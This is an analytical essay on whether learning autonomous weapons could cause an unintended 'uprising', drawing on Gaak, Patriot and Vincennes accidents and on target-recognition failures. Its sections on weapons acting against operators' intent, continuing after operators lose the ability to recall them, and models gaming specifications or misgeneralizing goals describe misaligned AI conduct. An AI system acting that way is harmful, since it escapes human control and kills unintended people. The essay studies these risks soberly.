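# Could autonomous weapons that learn cause an unintended uprising?

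## The claim, the weapons and what "uprising" would mean

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on. One example is the Phalanx gun, which has defended warships against incoming missiles since the 1970s and can find and shoot at them without an operator. Newer weapons add machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Some researchers and campaigners fear that a large fleet of these learning weapons could attack people its operators never meant to target. This could happen without anyone planning it and without the machines being conscious.

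Most opponents of autonomous weapons worry about things other than an uprising. When AI researchers signed an open letter against such weapons in 2015, Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* described the fear of a robot uprising as a fringe view within the movement. Mainstream opponents wanted humans to keep making the decision to kill, and feared that cheap weapons would spread to anyone who wanted them. An unintended uprising is a stranger idea, but people who know the weapons well have voiced parts of it, and those parts can be checked separately.

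### A robot in the car park

In June 2002 a wheeled robot called Gaak got out of the Magna science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire. It belonged to "Living Robots", a public experiment in which "predator" machines hunted "prey" machines for the charge in their batteries. Heather Roff, a political scientist who works on the ethics of war, opened an essay with the story, which a University of Oxford blog carried in February 2016. In her telling, Gaak was a predator that nobody watched for fifteen minutes. In that time it followed a barrier to a gap, went through, crossed a car park and reached the M1 motorway, where a driver almost hit it. Roff concluded that learning machines are unpredictable and that anyone thinking of arming one should take this into account.

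Reports from the time are less dramatic. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) appeared in The Independent the day after the escape. Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield University professor who led the project, told Higgens that he had turned his back for fifteen minutes and returned to find that Gaak had forced its way out of a small makeshift paddock. The robot went down an access slope, through the front door and as far as the main entrance to the car park, where a visitor from Sheffield nearly drove over it. Neither this report nor a short item in Orlando Weekly the same year, which ends in the parking lot, mentions a motorway. Roff's account matches Higgens's on the fifteen minutes, the enclosure and the near miss, but the M1 seems to have been added later.

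It is harder to tell whether Gaak was learning when it left. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, from the launch of the project, reported that Sharkey's team had given each robot a set of computerised "genes", settings that governed when, where and how fast it moved. From time to time the team would remove the two robots with the most energy, program half the genes of each into another robot, and let that robot replace the weakest. The team planned to repeat this for two years. Under this scheme, the robots adapt when a person programs a new generation, not while they are driving about.

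Sharkey did tell Higgens that the robots had "all learnt a significant amount" since March, and each one may also have adjusted itself while it ran. But Gaak was outside the arena that day, in a pen that, according to Orlando Weekly, held units due for repair. It had no prey or contest there to learn from. More likely, a robot with settings already in place, and possibly a fault, got through a flimsy fence.

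Gaak is weaker evidence than Roff took it to be. It did surprise the man who built it, who had not foreseen that it could find its way out of the building. But he said the robots were harmless and "won't be taking over just yet". Roff's deeper worry was about weapons that go on learning after deployment, and about sub-goals that might shift until the goals themselves changed. Gaak's settings changed only when somebody reprogrammed it, so it is poor evidence for or against that worry.

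### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), a profile of Roff's research, gives it as a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Weapons that a person supervises and can override also count if they can attack without waiting for that person. The 2023 edition, as quoted in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bareis and Bächle), has "an operator" instead of "a human operator" but otherwise keeps the core phrase.

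Roff objected to the word "select", asking whether it means choosing a target or only detecting one. The difference matters for a kind of missile that armed forces already use, which she described in her Oxford essay. Someone loads a picture of the target into the missile's computer. The missile flies to the area and scans the ground with its sensors. The computer compares the scene with the picture, and the missile strikes if they match. If selecting means detecting, the missile selected its target, and armed forces have had autonomous weapons for years. But if it means deciding what to attack, the person who loaded the picture selected the target, and the missile is merely automated.

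A United Nations expert group that has discussed these weapons for a decade agreed on its own description in September 2026. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by their operator. The description lists "identify" separately from "select", a distinction that Roff said the American wording blurred, but it doesn't settle which of the two the missile with the picture has done.

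Other definitions require that an autonomous weapon be able to change. France uses the term only for weapons that can alter their own rules of operation, especially their rules of attack, and Roff, in a 2015 law article, described autonomous weapons as able to learn and adapt where they operate. Hardly any weapons in service meet these definitions, but many, including the Phalanx, meet the American one. The American definition is more useful for thinking about an uprising because it keeps learning separate from autonomy. A weapon can be autonomous without having learned anything, and a person can still decide every shot when software has learned to recognise tanks.

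### How a weapon's software learns

A model for recognising targets consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the pixels of an image. To train one, engineers collect pictures and label each as a tank, lorry, tractor or empty field. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first answers are useless. A program measures how far each answer is from the label, adds up the error over many pictures, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the total. Each step of training replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L(w) is the total error, ∇L(w) points in the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many steps, most of the answers are right, and the engineers then test the model on pictures not used in training.

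Installing the model means copying w onto the weapon's computer. In flight, the model turns each camera frame into a set of scores, say 0.94 for "tank" and 0.03 for "tractor". An ordinary hand-written rule might then order an attack if the score for "tank" exceeds 0.9 and the object lies inside an area that the operator marked on a map. (The numbers are invented, but combining learned scores with written rules is common in robotics.) Nothing in this sequence changes w, so the model is called frozen. Barring faults, it gives the same frame the same score on the hundredth flight as on the first.

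A frozen model can still behave unexpectedly, because its camera will eventually capture something that was not in the training pictures. But its behavior cannot drift, so if it misclassifies snow-covered tractors in March, it would have misclassified them in January too, and a tester with the right picture could have found the error.

The other arrangement is learning in service, in which w keeps changing after deployment. The weapon's own computer can run further training steps on board, using what its sensors record. Alternatively, the weapons' recordings can go back to a base, where engineers retrain the model and send a new w to the whole fleet. Each weapon then stays fixed between updates, although the fleet's behaviour changes over the months. People can examine the new weights before any weapon uses them, which on-board training prevents unless somebody designs a pause into it. Magna's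 scheme for its robots, with new genes for each generation, was closer to these updates than to on-board training.

France's definition and Roff's 2015 definition both describe weapons that keep learning while in use, as do most warnings about machines that "learn to" turn on people. Weapons that stop learning before deployment cannot learn new behavior during a battle, but they can show behavior they already had that no one had noticed.

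### Four tests for an uprising

An event counts as an uprising here only if many weapons are involved, they act together, their actions go against their operators' intent, and they continue despite attempts to stop them. The word "uprising" suggests a motive, but an event can meet these conditions without one.

For example, an operator might launch a drone over a valley where he expects two armoured vehicles. The drone uses a frozen model that learned to recognise such vehicles, but it dives on a farmer's tractor and kills him. The attack passes one test, because it went against the operator's intent, but it fails the other three. Only one weapon was involved, it coordinated with no other, and the explosion ended the episode before anyone could try to stop it. The event is therefore an accident rather than an uprising, though it is no less serious.

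Many weapons going wrong at once would be an uprising only if they acted together, meaning that what one weapon did changed what others did. One might pass on a target, for instance, or the others might adjust their flight to it. Weapons that communicate and adjust in this way form a swarm. Suppose instead that a thousand drones running the same model, with no link between them, each hit a tractor in the same week, in valleys far apart. These drones are only a fleet, and their accidents are not an uprising because no attack helped or prompted another.

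Popular Science imagined the reverse case, in which a swarm of drones that attack only other drones finds its targets in the middle of a crowd. The swarm acts too fast for a person to approve a thousand targets one by one, and it dives in and explodes among the civilians. Many weapons act together here. Whether they act against their operators' intent is debatable, because they destroy what they were sent to destroy, but the operators had not thought about the crowd.

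Intent is the hardest of the four tests to apply. Roff feared that an adversary might hijack a learning weapon and use it against friendly troops. The attack would look like a revolt to its victims, but it would be sabotage because someone had planned it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was interviewed with Roff for Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He said his bigger worry was that a large deployed fleet would commit major atrocities and nobody would answer for them, because the people in charge could blame the robots. Roff had expressed much the same worry to Popular Science: "Suddenly everything becomes an accident." A government that had to explain an atrocity would have every reason to call it an uprising. Investigators would need the orders and the software logs to determine whether anyone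 had intended it.

A weapon can continue despite attempts to stop it without having anything like a will to resist. A drone that has lost its radio link carries on after its operator has ordered it home because the order never arrives. How long it carries on depends mostly on its fuel and ammunition. Roff said in the same interview that a single weapon with a limited payload, no connection to others and no way to reload has little opportunity for serious harm, but that this changes once weapons belong to a network. A machine that stays out of control for the last four minutes of its battery passes the test only in the most literal sense. A real uprising would have to outlast the first charge, and somebody or something would have to refuel and rearm the weapons.

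Gaak passes at most one of the tests. It went where Sharkey had not meant it to go, but it acted alone and a car stopped it.

### The empty hangar

Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the crudest version of the claim the empty hangar problem, according to Roff, who described it in both of her 2016 interviews. Nobody at the ministry expects to find a hangar empty one morning because the aircraft has decided to go to war. "That's just not going to happen," Roff told Kumar. She said that people will always be the ones who use these systems and decide to use them.

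This is right as far as it goes. It rules out every version in which inactive weapons start the fighting on their own, the kind most films use. An aircraft in a hangar has no fuel, bombs or orders until people supply them, and a target-recognition model computes nothing until someone switches it on.

The claim depends little on weapons launching themselves. An operator launched the tractor drone from its hangar, and operators would also have launched every weapon in a fleet that went wrong halfway through a campaign. Roff used the hangar example to criticize rather than to reassure. She objected to the habit of asking whether a human is "in the loop", meaning whether a person takes part in the weapon's cycle of decision and action. A person nearly always does, somewhere, and saying so can hide the real difficulty. She preferred to ask what task the commander has given the weapon, how wide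 that task is, and how much the commander knows and controls before handing it over. The more time and distance there are between the decision to launch and the use of force, the more conditions on the ground can change.

Two orders show what she meant. One sends a drone to strike a particular bridge ten minutes from now. The other sends forty drones to patrol a valley for three days and destroy any armour they find. A person launches the drones in both cases, but the second order leaves dozens of attacks to software with no further human input. The objection is weaker still for weapons that stay switched on. A crew that sets a ship's gun to fire at will has made one decision, perhaps weeks before the gun shoots at something it should not have.

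This also resolves an apparent contradiction in Roff's work. In February 2016 she warned of machines that decide which orders to follow, and by the autumn she was dismissing the idea of an aircraft that goes to war by itself. The two positions are compatible because her warning was about a weapon that learns after people have sent it out, and she was dismissing only the idea that it would send itself.

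### What Roff counted in 2016

At the United Nations talks of those years, delegates kept citing the same two or three weapons, usually the Israeli Harpy, a drone that seeks out radars, and an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data in 2015. Roff responded with a database that, by Kumar's account in September 2016, held 284 weapon systems. (Two months later she spoke of "about 250".)

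She studied weapons from the main manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries, which were Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She used public information to code each weapon on about twenty variables, mostly yes or no, such as whether it can navigate by GPS, recognise targets automatically or find its own way to a position. Most of the weapons were in use, and she marked the few still in development. Finally, she weighted the variables and combined them into three indices. Self-mobility measured how well a system moves by itself. Self-direction measured how well it finds and identifies a target once someone has given it an order. Self-determination covered setting or changing goals, planning and communication.

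Most "smart" weapons in 2016 scored high on mobility and direction, but few, if any, had capabilities of self-determination. They were good at reaching a place and hitting a target that someone had described, but had almost no ability to organise. This matters for the uprising claim because acting together depends on communication, and a long campaign against the operators' wishes would probably depend on planning.

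The count has limits. It includes only the five biggest exporters, so it leaves out Israeli manufacturers and their Harpy, which was widely discussed in Geneva. It records whether a capability is present but not how good it is, and it could not include secret weapons. Roff also did not think the gap would last. She saw the effort going into communications, target identification and learning, and expected commanders to give their systems "more things and vaguer tasks". In the Oxford essay she added that there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat. Both findings are ten years old, so they serve only as a baseline.

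### What armies field in 2025 and 2026

Many autonomous weapons in service use little or no machine learning. Ship guns like the Phalanx, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets (Israel's Trophy, Russia's Arena), and missile defences such as Iron Dome engage whatever meets criteria that people have set. South Korea and Israel also have fixed sentry guns that can fire at people. These weapons are stationary or mounted on crewed ships or vehicles, and they mostly target a narrow class of fast-moving objects.

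Learned target recognition has spread chiefly through small drones. Typically, a pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and a vision model tracks it for the last stretch, when jamming may have cut the radio link. Because the pilot has chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon on most readings of "select". Ukraine has built AI into its drones for this and other purposes since the Russian invasion. In May 2026, Al Jazeera and other outlets still reported that people there remained in control of operations. Bareis and Bächle had similarly judged that, worldwide, weapons wholly beyond human control were mostly a conceptual possibility and not yet a military reality.

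A few reports suggest that weapons have already attacked people without human control. A United Nations panel on Libya reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu 2 drone had hunted down and attacked a human target there the year before, which may have been the first attack of its kind. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a clearer case to New Scientist, claiming that two years earlier ten AI-controlled drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers and also gone after a tank. A Ukrainian drone-maker said the weapon had no connection to its operators, not even a video picture, and killed everything it found in a given area. Later in 2026, Russia was alleged to have used a fully autonomous weapon that killed three people in Ukraine.

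None of these accounts has solid proof behind it, and drone makers gain from a fearsome reputation. If the Ukrainian account is accurate, though, it matters for the uprising claim even though the drones did not disobey. They killed the people they were sent to kill, but their operators could not have called them back. Anyone who launches a weapon without a communications link gives up the ability to stop it if it goes wrong.

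The public evidence on learning in service has changed little since Roff wrote. There is still no good sign that any army fields a weapon that retrains its own model on board. Bareis and Bächle point out that states classify most of this work, which weakens that finding. It is still plausible, because a drone that destroys itself on its target has very little time to learn and no later flight on which to use a lesson. Roff noted, however, that American weapons have for decades received better components in successive "blocks", so a system from the 1960s can still be in use with much newer parts. Installing a retrained model is far easier than replacing a radar. If fleets of drones do change over time, it will most likely be because engineers at a base replace the old weights with new ones.

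Real swarms are small, as far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell. Israel used a swarm of AI-guided drones in Gaza in May 2021, apparently the first used in combat. The Ukrainian account involves ten drones, but it is unclear whether they communicated with one another, so they may have been operating separately. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working towards swarms of 250. The total number of drones in use is far larger. The writer David Kirichenko attributes almost 70 percent of all casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones, most of which are still steered by a person. The United States plans to have a command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer by October 2027, which suggests larger fleets. Engineers will decide separately for each system whether its weapons communicate with one another.

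## What accidents with automated weapons already show

Armed forces had automated weapons for decades before anyone trained one on examples, and some of those weapons killed people their operators did not mean to hit. An American cruiser destroyed an airliner in 1988, an American missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise in 2007. None of these weapons used machine learning, so the accidents give a baseline for what can go wrong without it.

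### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army has used the Patriot air-defence system since 1984. Its radar tracks objects, a computer classifies each track by written rules, and launchers fire interceptor missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot, had warned in 1992 against relying on this mode at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

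The Patriot batteries' task during the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the Tornado's flight path matched the computer's rules for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

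Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been tailored to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery did not have the second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. They had trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

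Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, discussed the case in a report for a Washington think tank, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He counted the computer's classification, the IFF and the human decision as three independent safeguards that failed together. They were not really independent, because the computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew had learned to accept what the computer displayed. The RAF inquiry found that an IFF reply would have prevented the classification. A single electrical fault therefore weakened all three safeguards.

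After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that crews could check a target before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at any active threat, and the first available one fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile but, by Hawley's account, detected a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The pilot died. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

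The causes are not fully settled. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and found no negligence. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Patriot might be misinterpreting IFF signals. Postol's explanation now looks unlikely for the Tornado, because the RAF inquiry found that the battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working and found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a challenge at any point in its mission.

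The cause of the F/A-18 shootdown is less clear. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile, whereas Hawley and Scharre describe a false track and an aircraft in the wrong place. Scharre adds that Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the aircraft. The board acknowledged that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

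### The gun at Lohatlha

The press first reported the South African accident as a story about a robot. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed a report that a "computerised" gun had swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame.

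The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He said that on 12 October eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the army's training centre at Lohatlha. Their crews were shooting at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left, along the line of soldiers, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

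By Lekota's account, the gun sensed nothing and made no decision, because all eight guns were on manual that day. In manual mode, the crew aims at the target and clamps the barrels in place. The gun also had an "electric" mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within set boundaries.

In January 2008, a board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Investigators examined the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. The army withdrew the guns pending inspection, and the board recommended a redesign.

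The board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a safe arc. If he was right, somebody had left out a standard precaution, but that would not mean the computer played a larger part in the accident. The full report might settle the point, but the army did not publish it. An opposition party was still demanding its release under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

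Accounts differ even on the length of the burst. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that Lekota said it lasted one-eighth of a second, which would mean one barrel fired at least 120 shells a second, far too fast for a gun of this size. Engelbrecht said the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. All three versions describe a short burst, and none supports the first story, in which the gun kept firing until it ran out of ammunition despite attempts to stop it.

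### The airliner over the Gulf

The computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes had the right data, but the crew misread it. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield.

Aegis recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily and gained speed slowly. It also recorded the airliner's IFF code, which was in the civilian mode throughout, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, an unofficial account. But people in the ship's control room called out a military code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and they concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched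 when it was nine miles away. All 290 people on board the airliner died. Seconds before the launch, the crew of another American warship, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft non-hostile and turned to other things.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis's data on altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as describing severe stress during the fight with the gunboats. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down on purpose, but the inquiry rejected that charge.

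Blaming the crew also suited the Navy. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. The recordings support the inquiry on the main point, but they cannot show whether a better display would have been harder to misread, which is partly a question about the machine.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. Scharre based his warning about autonomous weapons on this theory and illustrated it with the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

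On 28 March 1979 moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, though the clean-up cost a billion dollars.

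Perrow saw two properties at work in the plant. It had complex interactions, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways nobody had planned and the operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, so each failure set off the next before anyone could step in. He called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", by which he meant that they are inevitable in the long run, not that they are frequent.

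The F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory best. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to prevent a second accident, and because of this precaution, the order to make them ready caused them to fire. Hawley and Scharre both call the shootdowns normal accidents, but the Tornado shootdown fits less well because Hawley had foreseen the crews' misplaced trust eleven years earlier and the Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises. The Lohatlha accident hardly fits if the board of inquiry was right, because one broken part would explain most of it.

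Scharre's case for inevitability is partly arithmetic. If each encounter with a friendly aircraft carries a small chance p of a wrongful shot, the chance of at least one such shot in n independent encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. If testers have shown that a weapon is safe in 99.99 percent of encounters, p is 1 in 10,000, and a million encounters would still produce about a hundred wrongful shots.

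The Patriot did far better than that. The Defense Science Board counted 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, which gave the batteries millions of chances to see a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in that many chances is a rate of one in a million or lower, which an engineer could fairly call very reliable. But the batteries fired on only eleven occasions, nine of them at real ballistic missiles, so 18 percent of all engagements were against friendly aircraft, and a pilot could reasonably fear the system.

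Going from "unlikely" to "inevitable" also requires p to stay above some minimum. If people fix the cause of each accident and p falls quickly enough, the chance of another accident ever happening can stay well below one. Scharre answers that testers cannot try every combination of circumstances, so some faults always stay hidden. Hawley offers some evidence for this. The Army changed its training and procedures after 2003, but crews still had incidents of the same kind when later tests of Patriot software departed from the script.

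To judge how large an accident could be, Scharre used what he called damage potential, the harm a weapon can do before a person corrects it. He compared weapons that might have the same faulty sensor. The American anti-radar missile HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on its first target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting the wrong targets until it had no missiles left, and identical drones might share the fault.

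Scharre wanted a person to approve each attack because the pause stops one mistake from leading straight to the next. An American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells automatically marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but an operator still confirms every target.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous machinery for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and Hawley's examples include air traffic control centres and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff are highly skilled, expect things to go wrong, and learn from near misses.

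Scharre's own example is the US Navy's submarine service. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, it started SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost only one submarine since, USS Scorpion in 1968, and that Scorpion had never received SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen in those forty years. Other improvements may explain part of the drop, but the record suggests that careful organisation makes a substantial difference.

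Scharre doubted that armed forces could copy the submarine service's approach for autonomous weapons. The service is a small community with unusual habits, and the Soviet and Russian navies have had far more accidents with similar vessels. The Patriot units of 2003 were very different from the submarine service. Hawley described short courses, drills that crews learned by rote, and a personnel system that moved people on before they became proficient. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft after twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles.

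War removes some of the conditions that make high reliability possible. Submariners practise every day against the dangers of the sea, but an enemy, unlike the sea, looks for weak points and may jam a link or imitate a friendly signal. The SUBSAFE figures leave out combat losses, so they don't measure how well the method works against an opponent. Practice is scarce too. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and during thirty days of war, all the Patriot units together faced nine ballistic missiles.

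But the enemy did little to cause these accidents. No enemy was present at Lohatlha, and Iraqi deception did not cause the Patriot's errors. Better-run organisations would probably have loaded the missing IFF codes and inspected the pins. On this evidence, the optimists are right about many accidents, including some in wartime, and Scharre's pessimism is most convincing where an opponent is trying to make the weapon fail.

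### The accidents against the four tests

| Accident | Many weapons? | Acting together? | Against the operators' intent? | Continued despite attempts to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No | No | Partly | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lohatlha, 2007 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | No | No | No |

All four shootings were local failures. The column on intent needs explaining because nobody on the Vincennes wanted to kill airline passengers, but the captain chose that aircraft and the missiles went where he sent them. The Patriot crew also approved the shot at the Tornado, because the computer had classified the plane as a missile. The F/A-18 shootdown was the only one in which the weapon fired on its own when the person in charge had not meant it to.

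The last column shows that these weapons did not resist being stopped during the attack, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody tried to stop them. The burst at Lohatlha ended before anyone could react, and nobody tried to abort the interceptor that hit the F/A-18.

People did stop these weapons after the accidents. The South African army withdrew its guns. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the campaign. Hawley pointed out that the restriction did no harm partly by luck, because the approval process was too slow for most ballistic missiles and Iraq happened to fire no more. The coalition had made the Patriot safe by giving up most of its usefulness, which a commander under heavier attack might refuse to do.

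### What carries over to weapons that learn

Much of what went wrong in 2003 could happen again with a weapon that uses a learned model. A model that recognises aircraft would still depend on IFF, and its operators could still trust it too much or forget which mode it was in.

These accident rates do not predict how often a weapon that learns would fail. The Patriot's rate of one shootdown in a million encounters comes from using hand-written rules over Iraq and Kuwait, and a learned model with different weaknesses could do much better or much worse. Finding the cause of an accident would probably also be harder. The RAF's investigators could see that the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A learned model has no such list of criteria to correct, so engineers must retrain its weights and test it again.

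The accidents also provide little evidence for or against the possibility of an uprising. The guns at Lohatlha had no link through which one could have set off another, and every weapon involved had a crew close enough to switch it off by hand, unlike a drone out of radio range.

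## How a trained weapon comes to attack the wrong thing

A trained weapon can attack an unintended target even when its camera works and its weights are as the engineers left them.

Three separate faults in what a model has learned can make a trained weapon attack the wrong thing. In distribution shift, the conditions in use differ from those in training, and the model's skill fails. In specification gaming, the model scores well on the measure its designers chose, but in a way they did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the model remains skilled in new conditions, but its behavior serves a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns diplomats about all three but illustrates them only with invented scenarios. The evidence for them comes from tests of target recognition, from computer games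 and from cars.

### Why an unfamiliar scene can get a high score

Engineers usually take the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so the test measures the average error over scenes like those in the collection. The result is a fair forecast of accuracy in battle if the weapon meets a similar mix of scenes there, but if the mix differs, even a score of 99 percent doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

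The model's own scores often give no warning either. A typical classifier computes a raw number z for each type of object it knows, and then converts these numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

The sum runs over all the known types, so the scores always add up to 1. Suppose a drone's model was trained only on tanks, lorries and tractors, and it gives a snow-covered combine harvester raw numbers of 5, 1 and 0. The score for "tank" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.98. The formula only compares the known types with one another and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything from training.

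The rest follows without any malfunction. With a written rule that orders an attack above 0.9, the drone dives on the harvester.

A US Air Force experiment showed this gap between score and accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, then one of the service's senior intelligence officers, described it publicly in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence (see also Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, and still wanted the Air Force to pursue target recognition.

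If the program's confidence had been accurate, it would have been right nine times out of ten at that level, so it overstated its accuracy by about 65 percentage points. The figures are rounded, come from spoken remarks and describe one experimental program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the figures don't show which change made the program less accurate.

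### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments change one thing at a time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two plain settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from those settings, but 22.8 percent of the time on images from three more cluttered ones (a factory, a town and woodland). Guessing would have given 2.5 percent. An army could train on a wider range of settings, but the problem isn't limited to this network. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by the team that collected the images, also reported a steep drop on complex scenes and found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

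Shaya also varied how steeply the radar pointed down, one of the changes in the Air Force experiment. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Each network trained on the same number of images, and spreading them over more angles did not help.

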